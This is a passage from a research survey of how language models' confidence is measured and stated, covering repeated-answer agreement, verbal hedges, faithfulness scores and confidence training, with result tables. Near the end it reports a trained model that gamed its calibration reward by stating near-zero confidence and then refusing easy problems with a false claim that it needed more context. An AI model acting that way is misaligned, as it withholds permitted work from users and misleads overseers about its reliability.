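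Reasoning makes the gap harder to fill. A contributor to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, dates the lack of token probabilities for the company's reasoning models back to o1-preview, the first of them. Full access would not help much, because the final token is nearly certain once the reasoning has settled on an answer. If r is a piece of reasoning, the chance that the model gives answer a to question q is:

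p(a | q) = Σᵣ p(r | q) × p(a | q, r)

Suppose the model reasons about the bridge 100 times, concluding that the year was 1932 in 70 runs, 1931 in 20 and 1928 in 10, and each time repeats its conclusion as the answer. The last factor in the formula is close to 1 in every run, so "1928" gets the same near-perfect score as "1932". The uncertainty is in the first factor, the probability of each piece of reasoning. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that on a hard problem a model usually can't predict its answer until it has finished reasoning, so the 0.70 probability of 1932 can't be read from the first token of the reasoning either. Finding it requires running the model many times and counting the answers.

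## Confidence read from repeated answers

A developer can estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree, even if the model's provider doesn't return token probabilities. The score leaves out uncertainty about wording, as long as the developer can tell which answers mean the same thing.

### Sampling answers and grouping them by meaning

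*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known version of the method. They sample several answers to a question, group those with the same meaning, and calculate the entropy over the groups. In the bridge example, this semantic entropy is 1.16 bits, compared with 1.76 bits over the separate strings. Semantic entropy is lower because it excludes uncertainty about whether to write the bare year or a sentence. It gives one number for the whole question, whereas agreement is calculated for each answer, and is 0.70 for 1932 and 0.10 for 1928.

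Researchers usually have only a handful of samples. If the true agreement is 0.70, the value measured from ten samples will be off by more than 0.1 about 30% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1. They also tested a simpler version of their method that counts the answers in each group and ignores token probabilities. It worked about as well, and it can be used on closed models that don't provide those probabilities.

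"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" tested six chat models on trivia, general knowledge, biology, real search queries and arithmetic word problems. Semantic entropy, which is computed over the meanings of repeated answers, had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for entropy over their exact wording. P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, reached 0.698, even with solved examples and the sampled answers in the prompt.

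In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) compared confidence scores from repeated answers with confidence stated as a number, using newer models. They tested GPT-5 mini and the open model gpt-oss-120b on three sets of factual questions, and repeated answers had the lower ECE in all six combinations of model and question set. For GPT-5 mini on PopQA, which asks about many obscure people and works, the ECE was 0.11 for repeated answers and 0.33 for stated numbers. Each method had the higher AUROC in three combinations, so the advantage of repeated answers was in calibration more than in discrimination.

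Post-training also affects confidence scores from repeated answers. In the multiple-choice tests of Terranova and colleagues, instruction tuning improved the scores' discrimination but made their calibration worse, as it did for token probabilities.

### Deciding which answers agree

Farquhar and colleagues put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" pass this test when the question asks for the capital of France. They used GPT-3.5 to judge whether one answer implied the other.

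Grouping answers only when each implies the other can be too strict. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The year does not imply the full date, so the answers went into separate groups and the model appeared uncertain.

Other researchers count every answer that does not contradict the one they are rating. Suppose ten samples about the bridge contain "1932" six times, "the early 1930s" three times and "1928" once. If only answers with the same meaning count, "1932" has an agreement of 0.6 and "the early 1930s" has 0.3. If all compatible answers count, both have 0.9. The looser rule works for "the early 1930s", which nine samples support, but it overstates the support for "1932", because three of those nine samples don't give an exact year. An agreement score therefore means little unless the researcher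 also reports the rule.

Long answers need an extra step because two samples can differ even when the model is confident in both. If a model writes a biography twice, one version may discuss the person's family where the other discusses their career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, they had a model write questions that the claim would answer, then sampled three new answers to each question and averaged the entropies. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

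### Stability and truth

Agreement measures how stable an answer is. It predicts accuracy only if wrong answers tend to vary more than right ones.

Farquhar and colleagues use the word "confabulation" for an arbitrary error, one where another random draw might have produced a different answer. Asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model may name the correct variant, KRAS G12C, in one sample and G12D in the next. Repeating the question exposes this kind of error but not a misconception the model learned from its training text, because the model will give the same wrong answer every time, with agreement near 1. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They infer from their results that confabulations make up a large share of errors, which is reasonable for the models they tested, but the share could shrink as developers train models to answer more consistently.

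Low agreement doesn't prove an error either, because the samples can split evenly between two acceptable answers, as they can for the question about the Eagles' Super Bowl win.

The score also depends on the sampling settings. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises agreement on 1932 from 0.70 to 0.85, so 1932 would meet a 0.8 threshold for trusting an answer only at the lower temperature.

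Grouping answers by meaning keeps the model's wording from affecting measured agreement, but the wording of the prompt can still affect it. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 answers to each question from the open model OLMo 2 13B, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that also asked for expressions of uncertainty. They grouped the answers by meaning and found that the request changed how often the model gave each one. A request to hedge contains no evidence about, for example, who directed a film, so it should not have changed these frequencies.

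### More samples in reasoning models

Repeating a question takes a lot of compute when each answer follows thousands of tokens of reasoning. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) measured how much the extra runs improve confidence estimates. They tested three open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions, took the most common answer from up to eight runs, and scored that answer in three ways: agreement among the runs, the average confidence stated in the runs that gave it, and the mean of the two. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

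| Subject | Stated, 1 run | Stated, 8 runs | Agreement, 2 runs | Agreement, 8 runs | Combined, 2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Other sciences | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities, law and business | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

Both signals improved with more runs, but agreement still performed worse than stated confidence on average. One exception was law questions, where agreement over eight runs had an AUROC of 0.668 and stated confidence had 0.594.

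Combining agreement between runs with the model's stated confidence worked better with two runs than either signal alone did with eight. This is probably partly because agreement between two runs can only be 0.5 or 1, which leaves many answers tied, and the stated confidence separates them. The two signals also contained different information. Their rankings of the answers differed most with few runs and in mathematics, and combining them helped most in those same conditions.

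With gpt-oss-20b, agreement between repeated answers was a worse measure of confidence after long reasoning than after short reasoning, even when the total number of tokens was the same. A long run can consider and reject several answers before settling on one. Repeated runs may then give the same final answer more often, so that doubt appears in the reasoning within each run instead of as differences between final answers.

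### Faithfulness

Agreement also gives researchers something to compare a model's words with. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, call a response faithful if the decisiveness of each assertion matches the model's confidence in it. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give the assertion, judging only by the response. Confidence is the share of sampled answers that do not contradict it. For a response R with n assertions A₁ to Aₙ:

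faithfulness(R) = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ |decisiveness(Aᵢ) − confidence(Aᵢ)|

Suppose readers take "probably" to mean 0.70.

| Response | Decisiveness | Agreement | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1932" | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| "It probably opened in 1932" | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 |
| "It opened in 1928" | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "It probably opened in 1928" | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The year the bridge actually opened plays no part in the calculation. The score penalises unnecessary hedging as well as missing hedges.

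A model that gives nearly always consistent answers could get a high average faithfulness by never hedging. To prevent this, Yona and colleagues sort responses into ten groups by agreement, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1, and give each group equal weight. A model that never hedges then scores 0.5, because its faithfulness equals its agreement, which averages 0.5 over the groups.

In the 2024 tests, five Gemini and GPT models answered factual questions without hedging, even when their samples conflicted, and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking them to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA. Adding worked examples to the same instruction lowered that model's score to 0.53. GPT-4's highest score was 0.63. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tests with 16 models and ten sets of questions. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without a request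 for hedges, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several prompts for each set.

In 2026, Yona and colleagues gave 0.5 to 0.7 as the typical range for leading models. A short calculation shows that a model can reach this range even if its hedges are unrelated to how well its repeated answers agree.

| How the model chooses its decisiveness | Score |
|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 or 1 at random | 0.50 |
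| Any level between 0 and 1 at random | 0.67 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Equal to agreement | 1 |

The 2024 paper treats 0.5 as the score for any random level of decisiveness, but this is true only if the model picks between the two extremes. A model that added "there's an even chance that" to every answer would score 0.75, higher than every score above. A score of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that a model hedges more when its repeated answers agree less.

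Correlations between decisiveness and agreement are more informative, and they are low. Yona and colleagues found only a weak relation even in two of their best-scoring combinations, where the models hedged some consistent answers and stated unstable ones without hedging. Liu and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each model's average decisiveness and its average agreement across the sets of questions. It was between −0.22 and 0.23 for 14 of the 16 models.

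Some of the mismatch may come from the measurement, because these studies use another model to judge how decisive a phrase sounds. When Tao and colleagues gave the 2024 paper's instructions to GPT-5, its ratings of hedged sentences missed the human average by about 17 points out of 100. A small model trained on human ratings from the same survey missed by about 7 points. Errors of this size would weaken a correlation but could hardly hide a strong one.

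### Whether faithfulness is easier to achieve than accuracy

Yona and colleagues argue that developers can make models faithful even if they cannot make them recognise their own errors. Recognising an error requires information about the world that a model may lack, while being faithful only requires it to match its words to its tendency to give one answer or several, which its parameters determine. "I am confident" would then mean that the model would probably give the same answer again, and a user could rely on this whether or not the answer was true.

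The argument shows that the target exists, but not that a model can reach it in a single response. The parameters determine how 100 runs would turn out, but the model may not compute that result during any one of them. The target also changes with the temperature. If the operator lowers the temperature and agreement rises from 0.70 to 0.85, a hedge that was right before now expresses too much doubt. Training on fixed examples can also teach the wrong hedges, because the right hedge depends on what the model knows at the time, and further training changes that. Yona and colleagues raise this last problem and warn that a model might learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions somebody obscure.

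A more basic objection is that faithfulness may not be what users need. If a model has learned the wrong year and repeats it in every sample, the faithful reply is "It certainly opened in 1931". Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful model can still mislead in this way, since most people will take "certainly" to be about the bridge, not about what the model would say if asked again. Yona and colleagues call such consistent errors "honest mistakes" and argue that faithful hedges would at least mark the answers that change between samples. That would help, but how much depends on how many of a model's errors are unstable. Liu and colleagues found that faithfulness and calibration were only weakly related for most models.

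### Training words to match agreement

Prompts can help somewhat. Liu and colleagues had one model write instructions telling another to reflect on its confidence before answering, and these raised faithfulness by up to 61%. Eikema and colleagues changed the model itself, with a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and measured each answer's agreement with the other nine. They added hedges from a fixed list and trained the model on the hedged answers, without using an answer key.

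In the bridge example, about seven in ten training answers would say the bridge "likely" opened in 1932, because the list uses "likely" for an agreement above 0.55 and up to 0.70. The training set also keeps the rarer answers with their own hedges, so the model should learn to hedge without changing how often it gives each year. Either another model added the hedge within the sentence, or a fixed phrase such as "It is likely" followed the answer. The table gives the faithfulness scores on PopQA questions that were not in the training set.

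| Version | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Prompt asking for hedges | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Trained, phrase after the answer | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Trained, hedge in the sentence | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The largest model kept most of its gain on two other sets of questions, and its accuracy fell by no more than 3.6 percentage points on any of the three sets.

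This model's hedges followed agreement to a fair degree, even though its score of 0.78 is barely above the 0.75 for always expressing an even chance. It used the whole list of phrases, though mostly those for low agreement. If it had scattered the same hedges over its answers at random, it would have scored roughly 0.63.

However, the hedges can change what an answer says. The list assigns "almost impossible" to an agreement between 0.1 and 0.2, and "impossible" to anything lower. The 13B model used one of these two for more than half of its PopQA answers. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied that it was "almost impossible" that Roger Michell directed it. A reader would take this as a denial, although Roger Michell was the model's answer. An agreement of 0.1 also doesn't make an answer impossible, since it may be one of ten guesses that are equally likely to be right. "My best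 guess is Roger Michell, but I'm probably wrong" would state the answer and the doubt separately.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) describes an attempt to train a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to state its confidence as a percentage, based on ten sampled answers. Cacioli preregistered the plan, including the result that would end the project. At the start, the model gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its trivia answers, and the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554.

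Training used only questions where the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it falsehoods. This filter removed 893 of the 2,000 training questions, including nearly all those with low confidence targets. Most of the remaining examples had a target of 95%, and the model learned to output 95%. The AUROC fell to 0.509, accuracy dropped from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the registered rule required stopping.

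Cacioli then ran an unregistered version with all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with the percentages shuffled stayed at 0.501, so the gain came from the percentages and not from practice with the format. But the model trained on the unshuffled percentages almost always gave either 5% or 95%. Its answers were right 22.3% of the time at 5% and 77.1% of the time at 95%, so its confidence was about 17 or 18 points too extreme in both directions. Its accuracy was still down, at 49.7%. The result comes from one model and one training run, and nobody had predicted it.

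The rescue is also weaker evidence about agreement than the paper's title suggests. Cacioli set each percentage by counting how many of the ten samples were correct, which requires an answer key. If the model gave the same wrong answer ten times, its agreement would be 1 but its training target would be 5%. The count reached an AUROC of 0.999, far above anything agreement achieves, because it uses the answer key. The experiment taught Gemma to predict which trivia questions it gets wrong, whereas Faithful Uncertainty Tuning would have taught it to express certainty in a wrong answer it repeats.

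## Asking the model how confident it is

A user can ask for a confidence score in a chat window. The reply takes a few tokens, whereas estimating confidence from repeated answers takes many full responses. But the wording of the request affects the score, as does whether the user asks before or after the model answers.

### From a reply to a score

The simplest prompt asks for an answer and a percentage in one reply, and a program extracts the percentage. Xiong and colleagues compared several alternatives. The table shows the main kinds of prompt applied to the bridge example.

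| What the prompt asks for | Possible reply | Score for "1932" |
|---|---|---|
| An answer and a percentage | "1932, 95%" | 0.95 |
| An answer and a word from a fixed scale | "1932, high" | 0.70, if "high" stands for 0.6 to 0.8 |
| The three best guesses, each with a probability | "1932, 75%; 1931, 15%; 1928, 5%" | 0.75 |
| A confidence for each step of the reasoning | "Right bridge, 90%; right year, 80%" | 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 |
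| A percentage for an answer quoted in a new chat | "70%" | 0.70 |

If a model reports its confidence on a word scale, someone has to assign a number to each word. Lin, Hilton and Evans used five words from "lowest" to "highest". Tian and colleagues used phrases such as "almost certain" and took each phrase's value from a survey of how people understand it.

Asking for several guesses makes the model write out the alternatives, which may stop it from giving nearly all the probability to its first guess. The step-by-step method multiplies the confidences for the individual steps, which is correct only if every step has to be right and each confidence assumes that the earlier steps were right. The new-chat method is based on the observation that people find mistakes more easily in other people's work than in their own.

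In multiple-choice tests, researchers can ask a model to give a probability for each option, but the probabilities may not add up to 1. When this happened in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) divided each number by the total. If a model states 0.90, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, dividing by the total of 1.50 lowers the first option's score by a third, to 0.60.

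Xiong and colleagues also combined stated confidence with repeated answers. To score an answer, they added up the confidences of the samples that gave it and divided by the total for all samples. Suppose a model answers "1932" twice, with confidences of 0.95 and 0.90, and "1931" once, with 0.85. The score for 1932 is 1.85 / 2.70, or 0.69. Simple agreement would give 0.67. The stated confidences are often all high, and then weighting by them changes the score little.

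### Whether stated numbers beat other scores

Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to state its average accuracy on each type of arithmetic problem, so right and wrong answers to the same type of problem had the same target. The stated numbers remained moderately well calibrated on new types of problem. They were better calibrated than token probabilities on questions with several right answers, but not on multiplication and division.

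In May 2023, Tian and colleagues found that chat models did not need this training. On short factual questions, their stated confidence often had about half the ECE of probabilities estimated by sampling.

A month later, Xiong and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion. The models they tested mostly stated confidences between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5, and were right much less often than that. Better prompts reduced the ECE, although they helped less with more capable models. But the stated confidences had an AUROC of only 0.522, compared with 0.605 for methods that need access to the model's internal outputs, such as token probabilities.

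These findings are compatible, since a well-calibrated score can still rank answers poorly. The tests also differed. Xiong and colleagues included arithmetic, law and ethics, and some of their models had not been trained on human feedback, the training that harms token probabilities most.

Later comparisons have not shown that either stated confidence or token probabilities are better calibrated in general. Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated in GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. However, these models reasoned before choosing an option, which makes the final token almost certain, so token probabilities were bound to do badly in that test.

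### Hard questions and easy questions

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, and registered their main analyses in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. They were also overconfident when they rated supplied answers, about half of which were false. But all except the smallest model were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for the models.

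Psychologists have known about this hard-easy effect in people since the 1970s. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so changes less than accuracy does. Confidence therefore falls too little when questions become harder, which produces overconfidence, and rises too little when they become easier.

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test whose difficulty they could set before any model answered, to rule out overconfidence that comes only from the choice of questions. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, guesses the age at which the person will die, and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the actual probability. A guess can be nearly certain to fall within 20 years when the model is told that a man has reached 80, but has little chance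 of falling within one year when the model is told only that the person is male.

For the one-year margin, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, their stated confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. Stated confidence rose by 46 points between the two margins, while the true chance rose by 82.

| LifeEval result | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
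|---|---|---|
| Average true chance | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Increase in overconfidence per unit of difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Confidences that were multiples of 5% | 61% | 91% |

Difficulty here is 1 minus the chance that the best possible guess is right. A model whose confidence fell as much as difficulty rose would score about 0 in the fourth row, and one that always stated the same confidence would score about 1. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so its stated confidence of about 80% contained almost no information about how hard the question was. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.053.

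The reasoning models did very well on LifeEval, but the test may suit them unusually well because the life tables are public and could have been in the training data. A model that memorized them can calculate the probabilities it is asked for. The other results have a different weakness, because Michael and colleagues kept only questions to which every model gave a usable reply, which reduced the LSAT set from 230 questions to 86. They also dropped 54 replies that hedged with phrases such as "I'm not sure", although a test of confidence should include such replies.

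### Longer reasoning

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* reports much worse calibration in reasoning models. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and an early Gemini reasoning model on five sets of questions. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. They were well calibrated on older tests that they had nearly mastered, but badly calibrated on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual ones. For three of the four models, ECE rose almost exactly as accuracy fell, as would happen if their confidence hardly changed from one test to another.

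Mei and colleagues then varied how long two of the models reasoned. On GPQA, more reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, it barely improved accuracy, and the ECE rose. A model can work out the answer to a physics problem by reasoning, but it can't recover a date it never learned that way. It can still produce a plausible argument for the wrong date, which makes it more confident. This could also explain why reasoning models did so well on LifeEval, which rewards calculation.

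Asking a model to look for flaws in its reasoning can make its stated confidence more accurate. In one example, a model was asked when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a splash piece from the sculptor Richard Serra. It answered 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct year was 1969. The researchers then put its reasoning into a new session and asked for flaws. This time the model found that the reasoning relied on inexact biographical guesses, and it gave 20% confidence in the answer. Prompts that asked for flaws lowered the average ECE over the three hardest sets of questions. They improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident, so the method has to be tested on each model.

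### African languages and English

Most of these tests are in English. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities in English and 16 African languages. Seven open models answered the 500 professionally translated multiple-choice questions in AfriMMLU. The study used one prompt to measure the token probabilities of the option letters and a second to ask for an answer and a confidence level.

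In the African languages, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities. In English, the two errors were about equal. Stated confidence also ranked answers poorly, with an AUROC of 0.54 in the African languages and 0.71 in English, compared with 0.60 and 0.82 for token probabilities.

The difference between English and the African languages is hard to interpret because the models got only about half as many questions right in the African languages, and the hard-easy effect alone would produce more overconfidence there. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy matched, token probabilities were better calibrated in the African languages than in English.

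Comparing the two scores is fairer because both were measured on the same questions. The two prompts chose the same option on only 73% of African questions, so different answers could explain part of the gap. But the gap remained when Grimbly looked only at questions where both prompts gave the same answer. It appeared in six of the seven models, though it was small on a second test of whether one sentence follows from another.

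Grimbly reduced the ECE of stated confidence to 0.04 by recalibrating it separately for each language. The AUROC stayed near chance because the recalibration kept the scores in the same order. A speaker of Wolof or Amharic would see better-calibrated percentages, but these would hardly help them decide which answers to check.

### Rating the question before answering it

In all these tests, the model rated an answer that it had already written or been given. The most direct way to keep an answer's content out of the rating is to have the model estimate, before there is an answer, whether it can answer the question correctly. This also keeps the model's own answer out of the prompt, where it tends to raise the rating.

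Kadavath and colleagues called this quantity P(IK), the probability that "I know". They sampled many answers to each trivia question, graded them, and trained a model to predict how often it would be right, using an extra output rather than generated text. P(IK) worked well on questions like those in training and partly carried over to other tasks, but it was often badly calibrated there. It rose when the researchers added a relevant document or a useful hint to the prompt, as it should, because either one makes the model more likely to answer correctly.

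A user can get a similar estimate without any training. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* describes Answer-Free Confidence Estimation. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked a model how many of ten questions it could answer correctly, and used a separate prompt to get the answers. If the model replies that it can answer six, its confidence for the group is 0.60.

They compared this with the ordinary prompt, which asks for an answer and a confidence, on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The table shows the average of their expected calibration error (ECE) results for the hardest and easiest questions.

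| Model | Expert science: ordinary prompt | Expert science: answer-free | School and college biology: ordinary prompt | School and college biology: answer-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The answer-free estimates were far better calibrated on the expert questions. On the biology questions, which the models got right about 90% of the time, the estimates were too low and so were worse calibrated. Much of the improvement therefore came from generally lower confidence, which helps only when a model is overconfident. However, GPT-4o's estimates did follow difficulty more closely than before.

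The average ECE over all nine combinations of subject and level fell from 0.27 to 0.14 for Llama, from 0.33 to 0.14 for Claude and from 0.23 to 0.13 for GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues report a reduction of 58.4% for GPT-4o, but in their results for the separate subjects, that figure matches Claude, and the reduction for GPT-4o is about 43%.

The method both leaves out the answers and groups the questions. To separate these effects, the study used a third prompt, in which the model answered ten questions and then estimated how many were right. The average ECE was 0.25 for Llama, 0.39 for Claude and 0.18 for GPT-4o. Grouping therefore did little for Llama, made Claude worse, and accounted for about half of GPT-4o's improvement. The rest came from leaving out the answers.

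Even when the prompt leaves out the answers, other irrelevant text can still change the estimate. Models gave higher estimates when prompted to answer as an expert and lower ones when prompted to answer as a layman, but their accuracy hardly changed. An estimate for ten questions also can't show which of them the model will get wrong.

### Training a model to give its confidence first

*Confidence Before Answering* describes a way to train this kind of estimate for single questions. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model write its confidence and then an answer, several times for each question. The target for the stated confidence s was p, the share of these attempts that gave the right answer, and the reward was −(s − p)². A second reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They applied each reward only to the part of the text it scored.

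The confidence reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, s, equals its true success rate, p. This rate can change during training. If the model gets better at geometry, its success rate on geometry problems rises, and its stated confidence has to rise too.

The 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained only on mathematics. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.52 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.58 to 0.26 on factual questions. The next table compares the method with two ways of measuring confidence after an answer: a model trained to rate its finished answer, and a vote among repeated answers.

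| Method | Tokens needed for the score, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, code | AUROC, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence first | 10 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Trained rating after the answer | 840 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Vote among repeated answers | 9,549 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

Li and colleagues describe the AUROC values as broadly comparable. That is fair for code and facts, but the early estimate was clearly worse in mathematics. An estimate made before the model starts a calculation can hardly account for a mistake the model will make partway through.

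Another experiment shows a problem that affects only estimates of future success. The researchers trained a model first to answer correctly and then only to state its confidence accurately. It learned to state a confidence such as 0.003 and then refuse to solve an easy problem, saying that it needed more context. The estimate was almost perfect, because a refusal is never correct. A model can't make its confidence in the answer "1932" accurate this way, because nothing it does next affects when the bridge opened. Li and colleagues prevented the refusals by training for correct answers and accurate confidence together.

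### Two ratings with two targets

A model can also rate its confidence before it reasons and again after it answers. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) argue in *CALIBER* that the two ratings need different targets. The target for the first rating is the share of attempts that succeed, as in confidence-first training. The target for the second is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

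Suppose the bridge opened in 1932 and the model gives that year in 70 of 100 attempts. The target for the first rating is 0.70 in every attempt, and the target for the second is 1 after "1932" and 0 after "1931" or "1928". If a researcher used the share of successes for the second rating too, its target would be 0.70 after every answer. That would train the model to ignore the answer it is rating, a defect Seo and colleagues call answer-independence.

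The opposite mistake, training a rating given before the answer on targets of 1 or 0 for a single answer, should matter less in theory. The rating can't vary with an answer that doesn't exist yet, so the value that minimizes a squared penalty is still the success rate, and the only difference is that the targets are noisier.

Finlay and colleagues tested the argument by swapping the targets. They trained two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics and measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of the confidence ratings the models gave after answering.

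| Test | 7B, matched targets | 7B, swapped targets | 30B, matched targets | 30B, swapped targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.087 |
| GPQA | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.025 | 0.143 |
| TriviaQA | 0.082 | 0.128 | 0.111 | 0.256 |
| SimpleQA | 0.296 | 0.529 | 0.399 | 0.536 |

Matched targets gave better calibration in seven of the eight comparisons, with the largest differences on tests unlike the training questions. The effect on ranking was smaller and less consistent. The best AUROC on TriviaQA at both sizes came from a model that gave a single rating after its answer and was trained on the share of successes. This target doesn't depend on the particular answer, but the model still learns from it which questions are hard, and that alone can rank answers well on a test of mixed difficulty.

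On the three tests outside mathematics, the matched 7B model's second rating was on average 5 points higher than its first when the answer was right and 3.6 points lower when the answer was wrong. The second rating therefore contains some information about the particular answer, though not much.

Finlay and colleagues report calibration scores only for the rating after the answer. Their best evidence on early ratings comes from a simplified version of confidence-first training, which gave the 30B model an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.508 on mathematics. The model was right 83% of the time and apparently stated much the same confidence for every question. Early ratings can distinguish questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong, as the AUROC of 0.73 in the other study shows. But training can easily make the ratings nearly uniform, and the ECE won't reveal this.

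### The same models before and after answering

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured newer models' confidence before and after they answered, without training them. The first prompt told the model not to solve the problem, but to think briefly about its difficulty and possible mistakes, then give a percentage. After the model answered, a second prompt asked how likely the answer was to be correct.

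| Model and subject | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, facts | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, facts | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

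Ratings given after the answer were usually better than those given before it, but mostly by a small margin. In five open models, the AUROC rose by 0.02 to 0.08 in all 15 combinations of model and subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had both the largest gain and the largest drop. In mathematics, its ratings were no better than chance before the answer and fairly good after it, while in logic the ratings it gave before the answer ranked answers better.

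The two ratings differ in more than their timing, because only the first prompt told the model to think about possible mistakes. Kale also selected questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of a set. For a strong model, this raises the share of errors and makes the model look more overconfident than it would on the original tests. But the selection affects both ratings, so it can't easily explain the difference between them.

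Rating confidence after the answer took about 2.3 to 2.5 times as much computation as rating it before. Kale mainly proposes training a predictor that uses the model's activations from before it answers to predict a later confidence estimate. The predictor recovered part of the advantage of waiting.

### What a rating without an answer can replace

The bridge example shows how much information a rating leaves out when the model gives it before answering. Before the model samples an answer, the best rating is a constant 0.54, which has an expected Brier score of 0.54 × 0.46, or 0.248. Afterwards, the rating can depend on which year the model gave, and the expected score falls to 0.188.

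This loss occurs only if the answers vary. If the software always takes the most probable answer, the model will say "1932" every time, and the best rating is 0.70 both before and after the model answers. Kale ran the models this way, at a temperature of 0. The early rating then lacks only what the model has yet to work out, which may be very little for a remembered date and nearly everything for a long calculation, although Kale's results for GPT-5.4 show no such contrast.

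A rating given before the model answers can therefore replace one given afterwards when the decision is how to handle the question. A program can use the early rating to choose whether to search the web, pass the question to a stronger model or allow more time for reasoning, all before any answer is generated.

A rating given before the model answers can't replace a later one when the decision is about a specific answer. It can't detect a slip in one calculation, pick out the weakest claim in a paragraph or assess a date that a user found elsewhere. Keeping the answer out of the prompt separates the rating from the content completely, but the rating then measures the model's chance of answering the question correctly and can't meet the requirement that confidence change when the content changes. To find out how far to trust a date such as "1928", a user has to put it in the prompt, and the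 model's rating may then depend on who appears to have written it.

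## Why a confidence report is itself new output

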